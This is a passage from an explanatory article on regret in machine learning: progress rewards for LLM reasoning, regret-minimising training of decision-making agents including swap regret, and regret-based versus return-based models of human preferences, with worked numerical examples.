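| A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.4 |

In practice, nobody knows the best achievable chance of success at each stage, so Qu and colleagues reward *progress*, the change in that chance from one stage to the next. Stage 2 earns 0.4 in attempt A and nothing in attempt B. Summing these rewards over a whole attempt would cancel the intermediate values, as in per-step shaping, and A and B would earn the same bonus if they started with the same chance. The training objective avoids this by scoring each stage separately, as a continuation of reasoning written by an earlier version of the model.

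Qu and colleagues first examined an existing model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. On problems where it reasoned for more than 40 stages, further stages often did not improve its accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote over several answers worked better.

They then trained a smaller model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, in different ways and tested it on five sets of maths problems:

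| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 54.5% |
| Reward for the final answer | 55.0% |
| Reward for the final answer, minus a penalty for length | 50.8% |
| Reward for the final answer and for progress | 55.9% |

The progress reward nearly tripled the gain from ordinary training, but both gains were small. In experiments with another model, it achieved the same accuracy as ordinary training with 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens. Training with the progress reward takes more computation because the model has to write extra answers to measure progress. Qu and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal total computation.

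Regret in the trained models was measured against a hypothetical model that always answers correctly after one stage. Regret is then 1 minus the average accuracy over the token budget, so ranking methods by regret is the same as ranking them by average accuracy. Problems that no model of this size could solve also add regret that no training could remove.

### Regret as a training loss for decisions

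The benchmark is easier to calculate when an agent repeatedly chooses from a short list of options and later learns what each one would have earned. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* tested GPT-4 and other models on such problems and measured their cumulative regret against the best fixed choice. In most cases, the models' regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as it does for a no-regret learner, but GPT-4 failed in some simple cases.

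In one of them, two options alternated as the better choice. The worse option lost the learner between 9 and 10 points, and the loss from the better one gradually fell towards zero. A learner that always picks whichever option was better in the previous round would eventually lose about 9.5 points per round. Always picking the same option would lose about half as much, so the learner's average regret would stay near 4.75 points per round.

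The researchers therefore trained small neural networks to minimise regret directly. After each sequence of rounds, a program adds up each option's losses to find the best fixed choice, then calculates the network's regret against it. This benchmark is exact, and training needs no examples of correct decisions. In the cases where GPT-4 failed, the trained networks' regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds.

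In *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, Park and Ozdaglar (2026) analyse training with the average squared regret as the objective. They prove that for random sequences, training a very simple network has a *stationary point*, where small changes bring no first-order improvement, at a known no-regret algorithm. The algorithm picks each option with probability proportional to e^(−k × its total past loss), where k shrinks roughly like 1 over the square root of the number of rounds. If k is 0.1 and two options have total losses of 20 and 30 so far, it picks the one with the lower loss 73% of the time. The theorem doesn't show that training will reach this point, or that larger language models behave the same way.

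When the sequence is predictable, a learner that anticipates every change can have negative regret, and squaring then penalizes a regret of −5 as much as a regret of 5.

Park and Ozdaglar also propose a loss based on *swap regret*, which measures how much a learner would have gained by consistently replacing one of its choices with another. Suppose it picks A in five rounds where only C scores 1 point, then B in five rounds where only B scores 1 point. It earns 5 points, the same as if it had always chosen B or always chosen C, so its ordinary regret is 0. But replacing every A with C would have earned 5 more points, so its swap regret is 5. When several agents play a game repeatedly and none has swap regret in the long run, their average play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by replacing a recommended action with a different one.

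Language models are harder to train this way because they state their decisions in text, and a training program can't easily trace the regret back to individual words. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead have the model attempt each decision problem several times. They keep the attempts with the lowest regret, train the model to imitate them, including their written reasoning, and repeat the process. This improved the decisions of several models, including GPT-4o mini, and some of the improvement carried over to problems with different numbers of rounds and options.

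If every attempt faces the same fixed payoffs, the attempts with the lowest regret are those with the highest reward. When payoffs are random, the lowest-regret and highest-reward attempts can differ, because Park and colleagues calculate regret from each option's average payoff. An attempt that picked a poor option and got lucky can have both high reward and high regret. The designer has to know the average payoffs, which is easy in a simulation but rarely possible in real decisions, where nobody observes what the other options would have yielded.

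### Do people prefer more reward or less regret?

Developers often learn what people want by showing them two examples of behaviour and asking which is better. A computer then looks for the reward function that best explains the answers. The usual method assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher return:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(return of A − return of B))

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that they prefer the clip with less regret:

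P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret of B − regret of A))

Without randomness or discounting, the regret of a clip is V\* (the best return still achievable) at its start, minus both the total reward in the clip and V\* at its end. This equals the sum of the per-step regrets over the clip.

Suppose a robot is 10 steps from the exit of a maze and loses 1 point for each step it takes. In clip A, it takes two steps towards the exit. In clip B, it takes two steps away from the exit and picks up a coin worth 1 point.

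| Clip | Return | V\* at start | V\* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: towards the exit | −2 | −10 | −8 | 0 |
| B: away, with a coin | −1 | −10 | −12 | 3 |

The return model predicts that people prefer B 73% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they prefer A 95% of the time. Someone who wants the robot to leave the maze would probably choose A.

In the 2022 experiments, the regret model described people's choices better than the return model, and the reward functions learned with it led to better performance. The paper also proves that if people choose according to the regret model, unlimited data covering every comparison is enough to identify the optimal policies. The return model doesn't always guarantee this. For example, adding 2 points to the reward for every step changes the returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the return model predicts the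 same choices. But in a maze where the reward for each step is −1, the change would make it +1, and the robot would get the highest return by never leaving. The paper left tests with deep neural networks to future work, so its results don't show how well the regret model describes people who rate language models.

Return-based and regret-based models of preference make the same prediction when people compare complete answers to the same prompt. Both answers are measured against the same best achievable return, and no further reward follows either one, so the answer with the higher return also has less regret. The predictions can differ when people compare partial answers, such as part of a chain of reasoning, or answers to different prompts.

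Learning a reward function with the regret model takes a lot of computation, because the computer has to recalculate V\* whenever it changes the rewards. In *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by learning the policy directly. They assume that the optimal policy also earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Then an action's advantage, Q\* − V\*, equals a constant α times the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy gives to the action, so the computer can compare two clips using only the policy's probabilities. Suppose α is 1 and each clip contains two actions. If the policy gives each action a probability of 0.8 in clip A and 0.2 in clip B, the products are 0.64 and 0.04, and the model predicts that people prefer A with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. Training adjusts the policy until its predictions fit people's choices,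 without a separate reward function or any reinforcement learning.

### When raters misjudge what was possible

People can judge regret only by what they believe was achievable. Suppose the maze has a shortcut that puts the exit 4 steps from the start, in the opposite direction from the 10-step route, and the rater doesn't know about it. Both clips show two steps:

| Clip | True regret | Regret according to the rater |
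|---|---|---|
| Towards the shortcut | 0 | 4 |
| Along the known route | 4 | 0 |

The rater prefers the wrong clip because they misjudge how far the robot is from the exit at the end of each clip. They may also misjudge what was possible at the start, but that error cancels out when both clips start in the same place. If the clips show different tasks, the error can affect which one they prefer. For example, a rater who thinks a hard maths problem is easy may mark down an excellent attempt at it.

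The effect of the mistake depends on the learning method. A program that has a map of the maze and learns a reward function may infer that the rater dislikes something near the shortcut, and the robot may then avoid similar areas in other mazes. Contrastive preference learning does not learn a separate reward function, so it trains the robot to take the long route.
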